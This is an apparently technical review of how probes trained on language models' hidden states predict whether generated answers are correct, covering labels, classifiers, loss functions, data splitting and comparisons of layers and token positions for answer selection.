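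Some features reduce a layer without training a probe on it, for example by measuring how far its states lie from those of known correct answers. Others turn all layers into a single number. Srey and colleagues include one called circular variance, which scales each layer's token average $\bar{h}^{(\ell)}$ to length 1, averages the results over layers and subtracts the length of that average from 1:

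$$1 - \left\lVert \frac{1}{L+1} \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \frac{\bar{h}^{(\ell)}}{\lVert \bar{h}^{(\ell)} \rVert} \right\rVert$$

This measure is 0 if all layers point in the same direction and approaches 1 if they cancel out. For the two layer means in the toy example, (2, 2) and (1, 2), it is about 0.013, as it would be for any two vectors with the same angle of about 18 degrees between them. It measures how much the direction changed between the layers but doesn't record the direction itself, which a linear probe on the full vectors uses.

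## Labels, classifiers and loss functions

To train a probe, researchers pair each feature vector with a label for the answer's quality. A loss function measures how badly the probe's scores fit the labels, and training adjusts the probe's weights to reduce this loss. The choice of loss function strongly affects what the probe learns, because only some losses reward it for recognising easy questions.

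### Where labels come from

Labels usually come from sampling several answers per question and comparing each final answer with a known correct one. For each dataset, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, sampled eight answers to each of 6,000 questions, which gave them 48,000 labeled answers without human grading. A program can check multiple-choice answers by comparing letters, but for mathematics it has to test equivalence, since "6/5" and "1.2" are the same answer.

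The program also has to find the final answer in the text. Li and Zhu look for a boxed answer, then for phrases such as "the answer is", and otherwise take the last number. They allow a small numerical tolerance and use mathematical software to compare expressions where possible. If these rules do not confirm that an answer is correct, a language model judges it, given the problem and the correct answer.

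For code, the label is usually whether the program passes its unit tests, which compare its outputs on chosen inputs with the expected ones. A program that passes may still fail on other inputs. When the task is to predict what a given program returns, an exact check is possible. Guo and colleagues parse the predicted and true outputs as Python values, so differences in spacing or quotation marks don't affect the label.

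Many other subjects have reference answers but no simple rule for comparing them. *CLUE* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the Clue method, used questions from physics, law, finance and the humanities, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o label the generated answers, given the reference answers. Without the references, GPT-4o's verdicts matched these labels for only 54% of the answers from one model and 48% from another. A judge without a reference has to solve the problem itself instead of just comparing two answers.

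Summaries and long answers are rarely just right or wrong, so some researchers label them with a continuous score. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025) uses two such scores, ROUGE-L and AlignScore. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that an answer and its reference share in the same order, with gaps allowed, so a correct paraphrase can get a low score. AlignScore comes from a model trained to estimate whether one text supports another, so that model's mistakes become errors in the labels. A threshold can turn either score into a yes-or-no label, but this discards information. With a threshold of 0.5, an answer scoring 0.51 gets the same label as one scoring 0.95 and the opposite label from one scoring 0.49.

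*Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier for models that start from a text of blanks and gradually fill them in. The verifier scores the text after each block of 32 tokens. Because an unfinished answer has no result to check, each partial text in training gets the label of the completed answer. A negative label therefore means that the attempt eventually failed, even if the partial text was fine and the mistake came later.

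### Labeling errors

Strict rules mostly err by rejecting correct answers. In Li and Zhu's set of about 255,000 answers, the judge changed 7,788 labels (3.1%), 7,650 of them from incorrect to correct. The other 138 changed from correct to incorrect, which is odd because the judge was supposed to receive only answers that the rules had not accepted. The rules mishandled fractions, square roots and units, among other things. A probe trained on the uncorrected labels could learn to give lower scores to answers in such formats, and this would improve its results on a test set labeled by the same rules.

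Length limits can have a similar effect. Guo and colleagues stop generation after 1,024 tokens. An answer that reaches the limit often has no final result, so it counts as incorrect even if the reasoning was sound up to that point. When a solution is cut off, a rule that takes the last number in the text as the final answer can also pick up an intermediate result.

A model can also reach the right answer by guessing or by faulty reasoning. Suppose it can solve 60% of a set of four-option questions and guesses on the rest. It gets another 10% right by luck, so one in seven positive labels is for a guess. On yes-or-no questions, it would get another 20% right by luck, and the share would rise to one in four. Lucky answers are rarer in mathematics, but two errors can cancel out, or a model may have memorised the answer and written a faulty derivation for it. A high score from a probe trained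 on such labels predicts that the final answer is right but is weak evidence that the steps are valid. Checking the steps requires separate labels for them, from people or a stronger model.

*Your Reasoning Model is Secretly a Reward Model* limits its method to tasks with a reliable signal of success or failure, such as a deterministic checker or a reference answer. Most probes trained to predict correctness have the same limit.

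### Classifiers

#### Logistic regression

The most common classifier is logistic regression, the linear probe from above applied to the joined feature vector $f$. With $p_i = \sigma(w \cdot f_i + b)$ and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, training finds the weights that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[-y_i \ln p_i - (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The label $y_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. The first part of the loss is the cross-entropy, which is large for confident mistakes. A correct answer adds 0.11 to the sum if its predicted probability of being correct is 0.9, but 4.6 if that probability is 0.01. The second part penalises large weights, and a higher $\lambda$ makes the penalty stronger.

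If most training answers are correct, a probe can get a low loss by giving nearly everything a high score. Oh and colleagues therefore weight the two classes so that each has the same total weight. If a share $\pi$ of the answers is correct, a correct answer gets weight $1/(2\pi)$ and an incorrect one $1/(2(1-\pi))$. For $\pi = 0.8$, these are 0.625 and 2.5. With these weights, an answer with an 80% chance of being correct gets a score of 0.5, so the score is no longer the probability that the answer is correct. Oh and colleagues do this deliberately, so that a score below 0.5 marks a text as less promising than average. Recovering the real probabilities requires undoing the shift.

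#### Boosted trees

A decision tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold and assigns a value at the end of each path. Boosting adds many small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the previous ones. Unlike a linear probe, boosted trees can learn that a high value in one dimension matters only when another is low.

They don't need a joined vector. One way to use them is to treat every hidden state in a selected set $S$ as a separate example with its answer's label, then average the scores:

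$$s = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{h \in S} \sigma\Big(\sum_{m=1}^{M} \eta\, g_m(h)\Big)$$

Here $g_m$ is the $m$-th tree and $\eta$ is a small step size. With five layers and 16 tokens per answer, 5,000 answers provide 400,000 training examples of 4,096 numbers each. But there are only 5,000 labels, and the 80 examples from one answer are far from independent. Every state gets the label of the whole answer, including states from before a mistake.

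#### Nearest class centroid

Clue compares an answer's delta feature $\Delta$ with the averages for correct and incorrect answers, the success centroid $V_{\text{succ}}$ and the failure centroid $V_{\text{fail}}$. The distance from a centroid is an average over layers:

$$d(\Delta, V) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \lVert \Delta^{(\ell)} - V^{(\ell)} \rVert$$

With a single layer, squaring both distances and cancelling $\lVert \Delta \rVert^2$ turns the condition for a correct answer, $d(\Delta, V_{\text{succ}}) < d(\Delta, V_{\text{fail}})$, into

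$$2\,(V_{\text{succ}} - V_{\text{fail}}) \cdot \Delta > \lVert V_{\text{succ}} \rVert^2 - \lVert V_{\text{fail}} \rVert^2$$

This is a linear classifier whose weights are the difference between the centroids, though with several layers it is not exactly linear. To choose among candidates, Clue uses only the distance from the success centroid, so an answer can rank low because it is unusual in ways unrelated to correctness.

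Liang, Li and colleagues sampled 32 solutions per problem, pooled the solutions from all problems, and drew 10,000 correct and 10,000 incorrect ones at random. A problem with 31 correct solutions contributes mainly to the success centroid, and a problem with one correct solution contributes mainly to the failure centroid. The direction between the centroids therefore partly separates easy problems from hard ones. Subtracting the starting state removes only what was present before the reasoning began.

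Linear discriminant analysis adjusts the centroid difference for how the features vary together, using the weights $\Sigma^{-1}(V_{\text{succ}} - V_{\text{fail}})$, where $\Sigma$ is the within-class covariance matrix. For 4,096 features, this matrix has 8.4 million distinct entries to estimate. When Guo and colleagues applied the method directly to averaged hidden states in a preliminary experiment, it overfitted, so they reduced each layer to 50 principal components before applying it, which leaves 1,275 entries.

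#### Linear regression on a quality score

Vazhentsev and colleagues predict a continuous score from one number per layer. For each layer, they collect the hidden states of tokens from high-quality answers and compute the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The Mahalanobis distance of a new token,

$$(h - \mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h - \mu),$$

measures how unusual its hidden state is compared with those. Averaging over an answer's tokens gives one feature per layer, and a linear regression predicts the negative of the quality score by minimising the squared error. Distances from different layers rise and fall together, so the regression could assign them large weights of opposite sign that nearly cancel on the training data and fail on new answers. To prevent this, the features are first reduced to ten principal components.

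The training data also has to be split between estimating the means and covariances and fitting the regression. Tokens used to estimate a mean and covariance look less unusual than new tokens do, so a regression fitted on the same answers would learn from distances that are too small. After fitting the regression, Vazhentsev and colleagues re-estimate the means and covariances from all the training data.

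#### Networks over a sequence of states

A small network can process a sequence of hidden states without prior pooling. Li and Zhu shorten each step's state to 256 numbers, pass the sequence through a two-layer transformer, average the outputs $z_1, \dots, z_S$ and apply a linear score:

$$s = w \cdot \text{LN}\Big(\frac{1}{S}\sum_{k=1}^{S} z_k\Big) + b$$

Layer normalisation (LN) puts the average on a standard scale. The transformer lets each step's output depend on the other steps. A simpler network, which processes each step separately and then averages the outputs, did about as well in the reported tests, so most of the useful information may already be in the individual states.

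SWIFT, the method of Guo and colleagues, is simpler still. It joins all layers for each token into one vector $h_t$ and computes a score and a gate $g_t = \sigma(u \cdot h_t + c)$ between 0 and 1. The answer's score is the gated average of the token scores:

$$s = \frac{\sum_t g_t\,(w \cdot h_t + b)}{\sum_t g_t} = w \cdot \frac{\sum_t g_t h_t}{\sum_t g_t} + b$$

The right-hand side is a linear probe on a weighted mean of the hidden states. For Llama 3.1 8B, the method has about 270,000 parameters. The pseudocode in EleutherAI's *attention probes* has a similar structure but uses several sets of token weights, each with its own scoring vector.

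Oh and colleagues go beyond probing by training a small add-on to the model's own layers together with the classifier. The add-on changes the hidden states, so their verifier has to process the text again instead of reusing the states from generation.

### Joining features or averaging scores

The SWIFT formula shows that, for a linear score, scoring each token and then averaging gives the same result as averaging the hidden states and then scoring. The order matters when a nonlinear step, such as converting scores to probabilities, comes between scoring and averaging. Suppose two hidden states have scores of 6 and −1. Averaging the scores gives 2.5, or a probability of 0.92. Converting first gives probabilities of 0.998 and 0.27, which average 0.63. Averaging probabilities limits how much one extreme state can contribute.

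Scoring first also allows other ways to combine the scores. *TrajSelector*, which scores each reasoning step, could in principle use the minimum or the mean. Four steps with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9 have a higher mean than four steps at 0.65, but a much lower minimum. The minimum makes more sense if one wrong step makes the whole solution wrong, although a correct answer can then get a low score because one step was scored too low.

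Averaging scores reduces noise less when their errors are correlated. If $K$ scores have errors of equal variance and a correlation of $\rho$ between any two errors, the variance of the average error is $\rho + (1-\rho)/K$ times that of a single error. With eight layers and a correlation of 0.8, which is likely between neighbouring layers, this is 0.825, a reduction of only 17.5%. Averaging is still safer with a few hundred questions, but joining becomes a better option as the data grows because it can use differences between layers.

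Different classifiers may use different scales for their scores. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) points out that some verifiers output probabilities and others unbounded numbers, so their outputs need a common range before they are combined. It groups ranking and classification losses together on the grounds that both focus on the order of scores, which stays the same when one multiplies every score by a positive number and adds a constant. However, adding the constant changes the probabilities that a classification loss is meant to get right.

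### Pointwise and pairwise training

Cross-entropy is a pointwise loss, because it looks at one answer at a time. A pairwise loss compares a correct answer with an incorrect one to the same question. To see the difference, write the feature vector of answer $i$ as

$$f_i = q + a_i$$

where $q$ is the average feature vector of all answers to the question and $a_i$ is the answer's deviation from it. A linear score is then

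$$s_i = w \cdot q + w \cdot a_i + b$$

Pointwise training can lower its loss through $w \cdot q$ alone. Suppose three of four answers to an easy question are correct, and one of four answers to a hard question is correct. Predicting 0.5 for every answer gives an average cross-entropy of 0.693. Predicting 0.75 for each answer to the easy question and 0.25 for each answer to the hard one lowers it to 0.562, even though all answers to the same question still get the same score.

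For two answers to the same question, the question part and the constant $b$ cancel:

$$s_i - s_j = w \cdot (a_i - a_j)$$

The RankNet loss, named after a ranking method developed for web search, depends only on this difference. For a correct answer $i$ and an incorrect answer $j$, it is

$$\ln\big(1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}\big)$$

If scores depend only on the question, the difference is zero and the loss is $\ln 2$, or 0.693, for every pair. Learning question difficulty alone therefore can't lower the loss. This also holds for nonlinear classifiers, but they can still combine the question with the answer, for example by scoring short answers higher on easy questions and long answers higher on hard ones. Li and Zhu call the same expression a Bradley–Terry loss, and Guo and colleagues call it a DPO loss.

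#### Why a higher AUROC can mean worse selection

The question part also cancels when a linear probe chooses among answers to the same question. Learning how difficult a question is therefore does no harm in itself. The harm comes from features that relate to correctness differently across questions than among answers to one question. For example, hard questions tend to get longer answers, so length predicts mistakes across questions, but the longer answers to a given question may be more careful. A pointwise probe can learn to penalise length, which helps it tell hard questions from easy ones but leads it to choose the wrong answer. A feature that tracks difficulty across questions but varies at random among answers to the same question does less damage, though it still adds noise to the choice.

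Pooled AUROC barely reflects this problem. With 100 questions, four answers each and half of all answers correct, there are 200 × 200 = 40,000 pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. At most 400 (1%) are pairs of answers to the same question. Yudin reports that a binary classifier with a higher cross-validated AUROC can be worse at selecting answers than a pairwise probe with a lower AUROC. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a probe's AUROC was lower within questions than overall on every dataset, though still well above chance.

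#### What pairwise training costs

A question with $c$ correct answers out of $N$ provides $c(N-c)$ pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Three correct answers and one wrong one give three pairs, which all share the same wrong answer. Four correct or four wrong answers give none. If each answer to a question has a 95% chance of being correct, four samples include both correct and wrong answers 19% of the time, compared with 96% for 64 samples. Li and Zhu draw 64 per training problem. They also average the loss over each problem's pairs, because otherwise a problem with 32 correct answers would contribute 1,024 pairs and one with 63 correct answers only 63.

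Labeling errors do more damage in pairwise training than in pointwise training. If all eight answers to a question are correct but a checker rejects one because of its format, pointwise training gets one wrong label out of eight, while pairwise training gets seven pairs, all false, from a question that should have provided none. Most of the errors that Li and Zhu's judge corrected were correct answers labeled incorrect.

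The pairwise loss also stays the same if a different constant is added to each question's scores, so a threshold for rejecting answers needs separate calibration. Oh and colleagues need a threshold to decide when to regenerate a block and a ranking to choose among the alternatives, so they add the pointwise and pairwise losses. The pointwise loss restores the incentive to learn how difficult each question is.

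The evidence for pairwise training is mixed. Using the same network and data for both losses, Li and Zhu selected correct answers to school mathematics questions 85.9% of the time with the pairwise loss and 83.9% with cross-entropy, but on competition problems the difference was well within the variation between runs. Guo and colleagues found that cross-entropy did slightly better on competition mathematics, averaging 57.5% against 57.0%. Across their nine combinations of model and number of samples, each loss did better in four, and the two tied in one.

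InfoNCA, a loss that compares all candidates for a question at once, did worse than cross-entropy, at 55.1%, even though it also cancels the part of the score that depends only on the question. Removing the reward for learning question difficulty is evidently not enough to make a good selector. The pairwise loss is still the more natural choice when a probe will only be used to pick among candidates, but these results don't justify expecting a large gain from it.

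### Overfitting and splitting by question

Yudin's feature vector has 6,144 entries. A linear classifier with that many features and a bias term can perfectly fit any labels, even random ones, on up to 6,145 answers, provided their feature vectors are affinely independent. Without a penalty on the weights, logistic regression on such data does not converge, because larger weights can always reduce the loss further. High accuracy on the training answers is therefore no evidence that a probe has learned anything.

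More samples per question help less than more questions. In survey statistics, $n$ observations in groups of $m$, with a correlation of $\rho$ within groups, are worth about

$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent observations for estimating an average. For 500 questions with eight answers each and a correlation of 0.5, the 4,000 answers are worth about 890. The formula is only a rough guide for classifiers, but it shows why a large number of answers can be misleading.

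The main remedies for overfitting are a penalty on the weights, fewer features and early stopping, which ends training when the loss on held-out data stops improving. Guo and colleagues hold out 20% of the training data and stop after three passes without improvement in cross-entropy. For a probe that will choose among candidates, this criterion has the same weakness as pointwise training, since cross-entropy can improve just because the probe gets better at recognizing easy questions. Measuring how accurately the probe selects answers on held-out questions would be more direct but noisier.

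All answers to a question have to be on the same side of every split. If each question has eight answers and each answer is assigned at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing, almost every test answer will have at least one of the other seven in the training set (the chance of having none is about 1 in 78,000). The probe can then predict a question's success rate from features that all its answers share, which inflates pooled AUROC. This overlap can also inflate within-question AUROC. If three training answers to a question end in "15" and are correct, a probe that has memorised this will also score a test answer ending in "15" higher.

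Li and Zhu avoid this by using different problems for training and testing. For MATH-500, they train on the first 150 problems and test on the other 350. The validation data for choosing the penalty or the stopping point must also come from separate problems, so they set aside 20% of their training problems for it.

Error bars should also be computed with the question as the unit. In a Sudoku experiment, Oh and colleagues trained probes to find wrong cells, using 1,416 cells from at most 190 puzzles. They kept each puzzle's cells together in cross-validation and computed intervals by resampling puzzles instead of cells. They did not retrain the probes for each resample, so the intervals leave out the uncertainty from training the probes.

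## Comparisons of layers and token positions

When a 32-layer model writes a 500-token answer, its layers produce 16,000 hidden states. To find out which are most useful for judging the answer, researchers train the same kind of probe on different hidden states from the same answers and compare the results.

### A grid of layers and tokens

Piotrowski and colleagues compared layers and token positions to design LiLaVe, their boosted-tree verifier. They used five layers of Llama 3.1 8B (the 1st, 2nd, 4th, 8th and 16th from the end) and the first 32 and last 32 tokens of each answer. They trained a separate boosted-tree model for each of the 320 combinations of layer and token position, and tested these models on school mathematics, linear equations and competition problems.

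The last tokens gave the best predictions, most clearly for linear equations. The first tokens did worse but still beat chance, especially on the competition problems. The choice among the five layers made little difference, but the lowest was layer 17 of 32, so the experiment didn't cover the lower half of the model.

LiLaVe therefore uses all five layers and the last 16 tokens, and averages the 80 scores, which worked better than taking the minimum or maximum. In a separate test on GSM8K, boosted trees consistently outperformed logistic regression and two small neural networks, although the networks got little tuning.

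The table compares LiLaVe's AUROC with that of four other methods. GSM-Symbolic consists of new questions built from GSM8K templates, and its p2 variant adds two clauses to each question. Both text verifiers are versions of Llama 3.1 8B, trained on answers from either Mistral-7B or DeepSeekMath.

| Test set | LiLaVe | Token probabilities | Self-rating | Text verifier (Mistral data) | Text verifier (DeepSeek data) |
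|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| GSM-Symbolic | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| GSM-Symbolic-p2 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Linear equations | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| MATH-500 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

LiLaVe outperforms token probabilities and self-rating on every set, even though Piotrowski and colleagues chose the number of closing tokens that gave token probabilities their best results. It beats the better text verifier on two sets and loses to it on three. LiLaVe had the advantage of training on answers from the same model and on similar questions, while the text verifiers were trained on other models' answers. The table therefore compares complete systems and can't show whether hidden states are more informative than text.

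When two smaller models, Gemma 2 2B and Phi-3.5-mini, generated the answers, the AUROC was between 0.78 and 0.96 in nine of ten cases. The exception was Gemma on MATH-500, at 0.53. Gemma solved only about 5% of those problems, so there were few correct answers to learn from.

Results also depend on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the generated text is. Piotrowski and colleagues trained and tested classifiers on answers sampled at five temperatures from 0 to 1.1. On GSM8K, AUROC rose with the temperature of both the training and the test answers. On competition problems, raising the training temperature above 0.6 did not help further, and on linear equations temperature had little effect. Piotrowski and colleagues suggest that higher temperatures give more varied training answers, with both correct and incorrect answers to more questions, and that mistakes made at high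 temperature may be easier to detect. Part of the gain over temperature 0 could come from more data, since they sampled one answer per question at temperature 0 and eight at the others. The final version of LiLaVe trains on a mixture of temperatures from 0 to 1.

### What early tokens predict

The first few tokens of an answer contain almost none of the solution, but their hidden states may still predict success because they reflect how hard the question is. In *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation with 32 sampled answers per question from four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. They trained a linear probe on the final layer's hidden states about 15% of the way through each answer, then measured its AUROC on new questions, both across questions and among answers to the same question.

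| Average over four models | Across questions | Within questions |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| MATH-500 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Logic puzzles | 0.72 | 0.52 |

Most of the early signal disappears once the question is held fixed. The one clear exception is a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, whose AUROC on GSM8K fell only from 0.63 to 0.62.

In a second experiment on GSM8K, He and colleagues trained a small neural network at different points along the answer. They also cut the answers off at the same points, added "The answer is" and sampled 128 completions. Near the start, hardly any completions were correct, yet the network could already predict fairly well whether the full answer would be correct. Its AUROC then fell before rising again towards the end. They think the fall may occur because the question's influence fades as the answer gets longer. The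 late rise is less surprising, because the final result is nearly complete by then.

The visible text can also explain part of an early signal of correctness. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* looked at 412 answers that had not stated a result within their first 48 tokens. A probe on the hidden states of the prompt and those 48 tokens predicted eventual correctness with an AUROC of 0.758, while a classifier based on word frequencies in the same text reached 0.641. The hidden states did add some information, but only 45 of the answers were incorrect, and the 95% interval for the difference in AUROC runs from 0.032 to 0.206. Because the comparison pools answers to different questions, some of the probe's advantage may again come from recognising hard questions.

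### Positions along the reasoning

He and colleagues also compared later positions by within-question AUROC. They trained four probes in the same way, on one answer per question generated without random sampling, and tested them on the 32 sampled answers. The probes differed only in position, and each used the average hidden state of four neighbouring tokens. The averages over the four models were:

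| Position | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of the way through | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| End of the third step | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Step nearest to 80% | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Just before the final answer | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Later token positions generally give better results, but not always. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, the tokens just before the answer gave 0.48, slightly below chance, while the step nearest the 80% point gave 0.68.

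PAIR, the paper's own method, reached 0.76, 0.82 and 0.82 on the three sets. It divides each answer into phases by relative progress and trains a separate pairwise probe for each phase, because the second step may be preparation in one solution and the main calculation in another. It selects answers using the last phase, which separated correct from incorrect answers best. PAIR's lead over the four probes isn't due to position alone, because it trains on many pairs of sampled answers per question, while the others train on one answer per question.

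HSRM, the verifier of Li and Zhu, uses the hidden state at the end of every reasoning step. To see how much the extra states help, they varied the input on GSM8K with Qwen3-1.7B as the generator. They trained on 500 problems with 64 answers each and tested on 819 others with eight answers each:

| Input | Within-question AUROC | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Last state, last layer | 0.691 | 86.1% |
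| Step states, last layer | 0.714 | 86.3% |
| Last state, last four layers | 0.715 | 86.3% |
| Step states, last four layers | 0.724 | 86.9% |
| Text | 0.519 | 82.2% |
| Text and step states, last four layers | 0.707 | 86.2% |

The last state of the last layer alone provides most of the benefit. Adding the other steps and three more layers improved the selection on about six of the 819 problems. The ranking of the hidden-state inputs is uncertain because, in another experiment, Li and Zhu report 0.670 for what appears to be the same set-up as in the second row. The difference between that result and the second row's is larger than the difference between any two hidden-state inputs in the table.

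The words may still contain evidence of correctness, despite the poor result for text. Li and Zhu trained the text encoder from scratch, so it had to learn language and mathematics from solutions to 500 problems, whereas the hidden states come from a model that had already learned both from a huge amount of text. That model computes the hidden states from the question and the answer, so a good enough text verifier could in principle recover the same information.

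Position matters more when a model writes a long deliberation before its answer. In thinking mode, Qwen3 writes a deliberation, then a marker, then the solution. On MATH-500, HSRM's within-question AUROC for Qwen3-4B was 0.672 using the whole text but 0.884 using only the steps after the marker. For Qwen3-1.7B the increase was smaller, from 0.669 to 0.736. Li and Zhu point out that the deliberation may contain an error that is later corrected, so a hidden state from that stage can reflect a mistake that doesn't affect the final answer. HSRM also averages over steps, which gives the few steps after the marker little weight when dozens precede it.

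Best-of-8 accuracy rose much less, from 82.0% to 83.7% for the smaller model and from 86.3% to 87.0% for the larger one. Better ranking has little effect when nearly all answers to a question are correct, or none are. The thinking-mode accuracies appear to come from only about 100 problems, and fewer would have had both correct and incorrect answers. The jump to 0.884 therefore needs confirmation on a larger set.

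### One token or all of them

Whether a single token or an average over all tokens works better depends on where the relevant information is. EleutherAI compared the two on many text classification tasks, using two Gemma models of about 2 billion parameters. Averages were generally better on one collection of datasets, which included news topics, banking queries and jailbreak attempts. The last token was better on a second collection, Neurons In A Haystack.

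On the second collection, an attention probe with a single set of learned weights beat averaging, but even eight sets were not clearly better than the last token. An attention probe can put all its weight on the last token, so it should have been able to match that result, but training evidently doesn't always find the best position. None of these tasks involves judging whether an answer is correct, so the results are mainly a reason not to treat one kind of pooling as the default.

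Using all tokens works clearly better than using one when the error can be anywhere in a text. Rathmayr and colleagues looked for claims that a source text didn't support, and averaging hidden states over the answer's tokens beat both single positions they tested at all 28 combinations of layer and model. With the best layer for each method, the average reached an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.80, the second-last answer token 0.63 to 0.70, and the last prompt token 0.52.

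The last prompt token did much better in *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026), a study of financial questions, where it reached 0.68 to 0.72 on one benchmark, compared with 0.76 to 0.79 for an average over the answer. One likely reason is that Wang had a single answer per question, so a probe could score well by recognising hard questions. In the data of Rathmayr and colleagues, every source text has answers from six models, so the prompt is less informative about whether a particular answer is sound.

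Averaging can also hide an error that affects only a few tokens. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compared the maximum with the mean, using the same feature network and tuning budget for both. The maximum did better on all twelve model-dataset pairs, with average gains of 1.5 to 2.1 AUROC points on question answering. By contrast, the last token was the best fixed position in *ReLope* (2026), which predicts whether a model that processes images and text will answer correctly.

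The last token of the output may also come well after the answer. In *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked models short factual questions and limited outputs to 30 tokens. Llama 3.1 8B often answered in the first sentence and then continued to the limit, repeating or contradicting itself. Using the end of the first sentence instead of the last token raised the average AUROC for Llama over five datasets from 0.725 to 0.875. Mistral 7B usually stopped after one sentence, and its average rose much less, from 0.853 to 0.869. The end of the first sentence would be a poor choice for step-by-step mathematics, because the result comes last.

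### Why the best layer differs

Studies disagree about which layers are best, but they also differ in almost everything else:

| Study | Task | Tokens | AUROC | Best layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piotrowski and colleagues | Mathematics | Single tokens | Pooled | Little difference in the upper half |
| Li and Zhu | School mathematics | Step ends | Within-question | Mostly upper layers |
| Rathmayr and colleagues | Unsupported claims | Average | Pooled | 53% to 61% of the way up |
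| Wang | Financial questions | Average | Pooled | Plateau from about two thirds |
| Wang and colleagues | Short factual questions | Last token | Pooled | Intermediate, varies by dataset and model |

How well the last layer works probably depends partly on the task. The last layers prepare the next-token prediction, which may displace information about whether an earlier claim was true. Rathmayr and colleagues found that AUROC was 0.054 to 0.078 lower with the last layer than with the best one, and Azaria and Mitchell also found the last layer weaker on true and false sentences. For mathematics, the last layer did about as well as the others. But no study in the table compares these tasks with the same model, tokens and measure, so the evidence for a task effect is indirect.

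Differences between models are easier to isolate because Wang used the same task and pooling for three of them. The best layer was about two thirds of the way up in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, but halfway up in Llama 3.1 8B. Rathmayr and colleagues also found that the best layer was slightly lower for Llama than for the Qwen models, and Llama's was the lowest layer they tried. Choosing the wrong layer made little practical difference. For Llama, Wang's AUROC was 0.778 at layer 16 and 0.765 at layer 21.

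Some apparent differences between models come from the choice of token position. Wang and colleagues plotted AUROC by layer for Llama and Mistral, and the curves were noticeably more alike at the end of the first sentence than at the last token. The curves differed at the last token partly because one model kept writing after it had answered.

The choice of measure could also affect which layer scores best, since the layers that best separate easy questions from hard ones may not be those that best separate answers to the same question. None of the studies in the table reports both measures layer by layer, so the size of this effect is unknown. Where scores barely differ between layers, the top-scoring layer can be due to chance.

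Comparing the plateau of 0.76 to 0.79 with the lowest layers shows how much the model's processing contributes. In Wang's study, the average of the token embeddings, which reflects only the words in the answer, reached 0.67 to 0.70. In a smaller pilot, a probe on a model with random weights reached 0.625. These figures are therefore better baselines for the plateau than 0.5.

Wang and colleagues propose choosing the layer without labels, using the intrinsic dimension of its hidden states. This is roughly the number of independent directions in which the states vary, and it can be estimated from the distances between nearest neighbours. Their method picks the layer where intrinsic dimension reaches its first lasting peak. On question answering, its average AUROC was the same as that of picking the layer with the lowest validation loss on Llama (0.725) and slightly higher on Mistral (0.853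 against 0.846). The advantage was larger on summaries, at 0.608 against 0.591 on Llama and 0.771 against 0.712 on Mistral.

A probe can also use all layers and learn how to weight them. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) compared attention across layers with attention across the last 20 tokens. Attention across tokens was slightly better on data from the training distribution, but attention across layers was clearly better on data from a different distribution.

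### Effect on the selected answers

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee good selection. Piotrowski and colleagues sampled up to 16 answers per question and used LiLaVe to choose among them. With more samples, picking the highest-scoring answer became less accurate than majority voting. They suggest that a larger sample is more likely to include a wrong answer with a very high score. Weighted voting is less affected because several matching answers can still outvote that one. Weighted voting was the most accurate method on all four test sets, with the largest margin on competition problems and only a small one on the two GSM-Symbolic sets.

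LiLaVe can also save computation. The system generates one answer and accepts it if its score is high enough; otherwise it generates more and takes a vote. Over a wide range of budgets, this was more accurate than majority voting with the same total number of samples. In tests of self-correction, asking Llama to correct every answer lowered accuracy by 15 to 30 percentage points because it made many correct answers wrong. Asking it to correct only low-scoring answers clearly improved accuracy on linear equations and GSM-Symbolic-p2. However, the best score threshold varied between datasets, and a real system would have to choose it on separate data.

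Increasing the number of sampled answers from eight to 64 raised HSRM's accuracy by between 0 and 1.2 percentage points. Li and Zhu compare HSRM with simple rules, such as picking the shortest answer or the one with the highest probability, but not with majority voting, so it is unclear whether HSRM would beat majority voting. Each cell in the table gives HSRM's best-of-8 accuracy in percent, followed by that of the best simple rule. AIME and OlympiadBench are sets of harder competition problems.

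| | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 85.6 / 83.2 | 92.6 / 92.2 | 95.0 / 94.3 | 95.8 / 95.4 |
| MATH-500 | 77.3 / 76.4 | 85.8 / 86.2 | 87.0 / 86.8 | 87.8 / 87.6 |
| AIME | 9.1 / 7.4 | 18.6 / 18.6 | 17.7 / 19.3 | 21.7 / 21.7 |
| OlympiadBench | 41.6 / 40.0 | 50.1 / 49.2 | 53.0 / 51.4 | 53.1 / 52.5 |

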